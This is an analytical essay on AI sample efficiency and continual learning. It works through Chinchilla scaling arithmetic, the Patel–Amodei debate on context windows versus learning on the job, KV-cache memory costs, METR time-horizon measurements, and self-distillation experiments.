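Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller lowers the size term by about 0.34% and raises the data term by about 0.28%. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel out:

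a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reaches the same condition by calculus. It means that the size term is b/a, or 0.82, times the data term, and that together they come to 1.82 times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term is zero. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is any worse, and since it changes slowly with *D*, this permits a large cut in data:

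(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The same formula gives the savings for models of finite size.

| Parameters, compared with the compute-optimal model | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
| 100 times | 6.0 times less | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times less | 137 times more |
| Infinite | 8.5 times less | Infinite |

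A model 20 times larger, like Patel's brain, would need about 4.5 times less data. Using other constants doesn't change the result much. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the original fit, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) puts both exponents at about 0.353 for a different dataset, which lowers the maximum saving to about 7 times. Dividing a gap of 75,000 to 200,000 by 8.5 still leaves a gap of about 9,000 to 24,000.

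The figure of 8.5 depends on several assumptions, including that the model started at the compute-optimal split. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that released models rarely do. Developers prefer smaller models trained on more tokens because they are cheaper to run. If a model has trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens for its size, the maximum saving rises to about 29 times.

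Infinity is also far from any model researchers have trained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts large runs poorly, and does worse the further they are from the runs used to fit it. The formula also has no term for overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data and does worse on other data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) finds that overfitting eventually occurs when developers keep enlarging a model, or repeating its data, without changing the rest of the recipe.

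Changing the training method lets models learn from much less data. Kim and colleagues combined larger models and repeated data with much stronger safeguards against overfitting, and averaged the predictions of several models. With 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person, they needed 5.17 times less data than their baseline. *q0* (2026) trains several models over hundreds of passes through the same text, and matches the benchmark scores of training on about 14 to 16 times as much data.

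These savings overlap with the savings from size, so multiplying the two counts some of them twice. Even then, 8.5 times 16 is only 136, which leaves a gap of at least 550 times. Patel is right that size alone won't close it. He adds that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether", but every better recipe also puts models on a different curve, so this is a weaker criticism of the labs than it sounds.

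### Is the comparison fair?

The calculation holds the loss constant, but people would do badly on that measure. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022, as Samuel Knoche notes in an essay on the forum LessWrong. A person with 200 million words of experience and a model with 20 trillion have learned to do different things, so the ratio of their data doesn't measure how efficiently they learn the same task.

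Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from comparisons like this, because people bring a great deal of knowledge to any new task. He cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize its objects. Players took under two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the altered version. An RL agent that played a similar game was largely unaffected when objects lost their familiar appearance, because its training had not started from any knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

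He also counts what children see. The eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, so by the age of 12 a child has received about 15 times as much information as there is in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, although they miss much of that information. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the comments on Knoche's essay. It is a good reply, because if removing most of the data makes so little difference to general intelligence, the data can't be the main explanation for it.

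People who share Patel's view often cite self-driving cars, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Knoche objects that the teenager has had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, and has a brain far larger than any model a car's computer can run. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion compressed parameters. Even after allowing for the 16 years, Patel had estimated the difference at 1,000 to 10,000 times.

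Byrnes proposed a fairer test, in which any general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm could then drive. Knoche conceded that some ideas were still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That system practises inside its own learned model of a game. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was above the human level, though people did better on 11 of them. Knoche expects such methods to need less data by using more compute, and thinks AI could automate many jobs even if it always needed 100 times more data than people.

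Another reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts Patel's number but objects that it is "measuring the wrong loop". A lab pays for training once, so for most purposes it matters more how quickly the finished model can learn something new.

Patel's essay also makes an argument about finished models. If pre-training is the model's equivalent of evolution, the model should have caught up with humans by the end of it. Yet each further skill seems to take hundreds of experts writing examples, then hundreds or thousands of attempts at every task. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, and an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The evolution analogy can't explain this difference. But Patel's evidence for the difference is job advertisements and data companies' revenue, which reflect how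 much data the labs find worth buying, not how little a model needs. To measure that, researchers would have to give a trained model and a new employee the same unfamiliar software and count the examples each needed.

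## Can the context window replace learning on the job?

Patel asked Amodei when an AI system would be able to pick up, while working, the skill that a video editor has after six months on the job. Patel employs video editors, who spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes and how to weigh one against the other. He had already built his own tools for parts of the job. When he asks a language model for the best clips in a transcript, the answer is perhaps a seven out of ten, but he can't coach the model to do better next month as he could an employee, so he still hires people.

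Patel thinks AI lacks continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience gained in use, usually by updating the weights after release. Amodei thinks AI may not need it.

### Reading up on the job

Amodei argued that a model can learn from context what broad training leaves out. It adapts to the text in its context window, the tokens it can consider at once, while its weights stay the same. He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. (That is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.) Coding agents already work this way. A new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, he said, but "the model just did it in the context". If a million tokens is too few, a lab can train on longer contexts and learn to serve them, which he called an engineering problem, not a research problem.

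An AI editor would therefore watch Patel's earlier interviews, read the reactions on Twitter, study the history of his edits, and ask him and his staff questions. Amodei described in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two.

Patel replied that coding is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because if reading the codebase gives a model everything a person would have learned in months, the context window has replaced that learning.

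They more or less agree about knowledge that somebody has written down. Editing is a harder case because much of it depends on taste, though records can reflect some of that taste. If Patel keeps his raw footage, comparing it with the finished episodes shows every cut he approved. It doesn't show why, but a model could ask him. The problem is that the model loses his answers when the session ends.

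Patel had given examples of this in a 2025 essay, which Mowshowitz (2025) answered point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs but become useful once it has his rewrites as examples. The next session starts from scratch. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

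Mowshowitz suggested that Patel start each session with a file of his past rewrites, and that programmers put the reason for an improvement in a comment beside the code. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a general case for this approach, combining long contexts with good summaries and detailed documentation. The approach should work well for anything a person can put into words. But whoever writes the notes, human or model, has to guess what will matter later, and Claude Code lost the improvement because of a bad guess.

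### What a long context costs

A transformer keeps some working for every token in the session. At each layer it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which later tokens use to find the earlier token and draw on it. The key-value (KV) cache stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. In a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel takes Llama 3 70B, a 2024 Meta model with 70 billion parameters, as his reference. Its cache grows by 320 KB per token:

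80 layers × 8 key-value pairs × 2 lists per pair × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The model's weights take up 140 GB, and all its users share them. Each session needs its own cache.

| Tokens in context | KV cache | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 0.3 times |
| 1 million | 328 GB | 2.3 times |
| 10 million | 3.3 TB | 23 times |
| 100 million | 33 TB | 234 times |

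At Patel's rate of 2,000 words heard or read an hour, the editor would need a context of around 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens, for six months of full-time work. That is not far above the windows of 1 to 2 million tokens that several companies offered, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported early in 2026. (Patel had told Amodei that windows were still in much the same range as GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000, which was out of date.) But editors work with video. At a million tokens an hour, 26 three-hour interviews would take 78 million tokens. At Llama 3's rate of memory use per token, the cache for a single editor would fill almost two of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, which have about 14 TB of fast memory each.

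Newer designs store less per token, and Patel mentions methods that compress the cache or let each token attend to only part of it. He doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. Amodei said the difficulty was storing and moving the cache, but that he no longer followed the details.

Patel also compares the cache with the model's weights. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token. The cache takes up about 35 million times as much memory per token. Patel calls this a difference in the amount of information stored, but the difference in information is far smaller. A program can rebuild the whole cache from the text and the weights, so the cache can't contain more information about the session than the text does. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough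 to identify any one of them. The context therefore holds at most about 230 times as much information per token as the weights. Patel's broader point is still correct, since a model retains far more of what is in its context than of what it trained on.

A model with a large context window may also use it poorly. Patel told Amodei that people report a decline in quality when contexts get very long, though neither man gave a figure. Amodei accepted that this can happen. He said that if a lab trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, "maybe you get these degradations".

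### From short contexts to long tasks

Four months later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel used that remark against him, reading it as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones. He asks how, if it doesn't, practice at many office tasks could teach a model to build a business from scratch. He adds, "Maybe I'm reading too much into it".

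Amodei's remark was about the length of the input, which is different from the length of the task, and it doesn't mention RL. A model has to keep track of where each token stands in the sequence, and positions beyond those in its training are unfamiliar. It can make mistakes there even if its skill at planning carries over perfectly. An agent can also work for days within a short window by keeping notes.

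It does weaken Amodei's case in another way. If a lab has to train at every length it wants to serve, then models don't generalize freely from short contexts to long ones, and the lab has to use compute on long training. A single rollout of 10 million tokens uses about as many tokens as 80 rollouts in Xiaomi's training of MiMo-V2.6. Patel asked in the interview whether longer contexts would mean fewer samples for the same compute, but moved on before Amodei could answer.

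Measurements of task length are better evidence on Patel's question. METR, which also ran the trials of programmers' speed, gives models tasks and defines each task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few very long tasks and many of the human times were guesses.

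*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance of it exceeding about 40 hours.

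A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from February 2026, found the same pace in METR's earlier data and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. It hadn't slowed by November, which supports Amodei's case, although RL may not account for all of the growth.

Models clearly can do long tasks. It is harder to tell whether they learned this from short ones, because labs have presumably been training on longer tasks too. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, each doubling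 of task length adds roughly the same difficulty, so the recent doublings are more comparable with one another than with the early ones.

The November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

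The gap is even wider inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon for the same model was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, and compared it with internal horizons that work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

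These ratios are shaky. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, and no model could reach the 80% threshold if messy data made more than a fifth of the tasks impossible. But Patel would predict a gap in this direction. A benchmark task has to come with everything needed to solve it, whereas a task at a company may depend on a conversation from last spring. Poor judgment may also explain some of the gap, and a longer context wouldn't fix that.

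### Moving a session into the weights

Patel's preferred solution is to transfer what a model learns during a session into its weights. The obvious way is to train the model to predict the transcript of the session, but he points out that people don't get better at a job by memorizing everything anyone said. He has more hope for on-policy self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. Suppose a podcaster has spent a session explaining to a model that the best clips are the ones where a guest concedes a point. The training would then go like this:

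1. The student, which is the model without the session in its context, gets a new transcript and writes down its choice of clips.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with the session in its context, goes through the student's answer. At each token it gives the probabilities that it would have assigned to every possible next token.
3. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
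4. This repeats with other transcripts, until the student chooses clips much as the teacher would, but without needing the session.

At the point where the student names a clip, it might give "joke" a probability of 60% and "concession" 10%, while the teacher gives them 15% and 70%. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that the method is equivalent to RL with a reward for each token:

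reward = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Here "joke" gets ln(0.15/0.60), or −1.39, and "concession" gets ln(0.70/0.10), or +1.95. Unlike GRPO, self-distillation scores every token separately, needs only one attempt per prompt and uses no checker. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can teach itself because judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, especially when the model has extra information such as a worked solution or feedback on the attempt.

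In their experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher expert demonstrations instead of a work session. In one, they taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters of 2025, which had happened after its pre-training data ended, using Wikipedia articles totaling about 200,000 tokens. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

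| How the model got the facts | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 0% | 0% |
| Training to predict the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training to imitate answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

The last row supports Amodei. For facts, reading the right article worked slightly better than the best change to the weights. The comparison slightly favors the context window, because the researchers always supplied the right article, which a real assistant would have to find.

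Training a model on something new can overwrite what it knew before. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, calling software tools and clinical reasoning. With ordinary imitation, each skill declined once training moved to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. One likely reason is that the teacher is the same model, so training never pushes the student toward a very different way of writing. In the tool-use test, the self-distilled model's probabilities moved about half as far from the original model's as the imitation-trained model's did.

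Larger models gained more from self-distillation. It did worse than imitation in a model with 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points with 7 billion and by seven points with 14 billion, presumably because larger models get more out of a demonstration. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as imitation. The student also began some answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text.

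A demonstration by an expert is much tidier than six months of remarks from an employer, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work. Some forgetting also remained. *iSDFT* (2026), a September follow-up, points out that the original method always trains the student to match the teacher completely, which is the setting that most favours new learning over old. Patel also notes that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from the mistake, and the teacher's feedback on the rest is of little use. He thinks researchers can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the answer from that point on.

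The method also can't teach the student anything the teacher didn't pick up from its context, so if a model fails to make sense of six months of material, there is nothing to distil. Patel's route to continual learning therefore depends on the long contexts Amodei promises, at least up to the length of a session.

### Systems or science?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the search for a human-like way of learning is a distraction. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that researchers can't leave it alone. He expects larger versions of existing systems to become indistinguishable from a person who learns. He sees this as a matter of system design. Few people have gathered the records of their job in a form a model can search, so a model that seems unable to learn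 the job may never have had the material.

That fits the editor well up to a point. A system with access to every past episode, its audience figures and Patel's comments would surely beat the bare transcript tool, which he scored at seven out of ten. But it may not keep improving as a person does, because each time it looks up a hundred old comments, it has to work out their overall lesson again.

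Commercial products have mostly followed Lambert's approach. Transformer explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database, and that its weights don't change after release. Google lets customers of its Vertex AI service adapt Gemini with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. This changes how the model behaves, but it suits small adjustments better than new skills, and someone has to prepare the data and start the training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* finds no leading model that learns by updating its own weights while in use.

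In his June essay, Patel gives Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, as the nearest thing to an exception. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggestions people accept. But it learns the same thing for everyone, and Patel knew of no product that learned different things for different users. One person's session doesn't contain enough data for that kind of training. Patel suggests that a model could stretch the data by building simulations of its user's work and practising in them overnight, though he calls this much more speculative.

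Google has published two designs that go further. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning updates some layers faster than others. HOPE, the model Google built with it, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less. He wants to see a system that collects its own training data from new experiences and identifies for itself the problem it is solving.

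Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026, which has less than a month left. Amodei's estimate of a year or two runs until February 2028. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn the details of a job as well as a person does.

Labs may also have reasons to hold back a method that works. Developers test a model's safety before they release it, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January that those tests may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning afterward.
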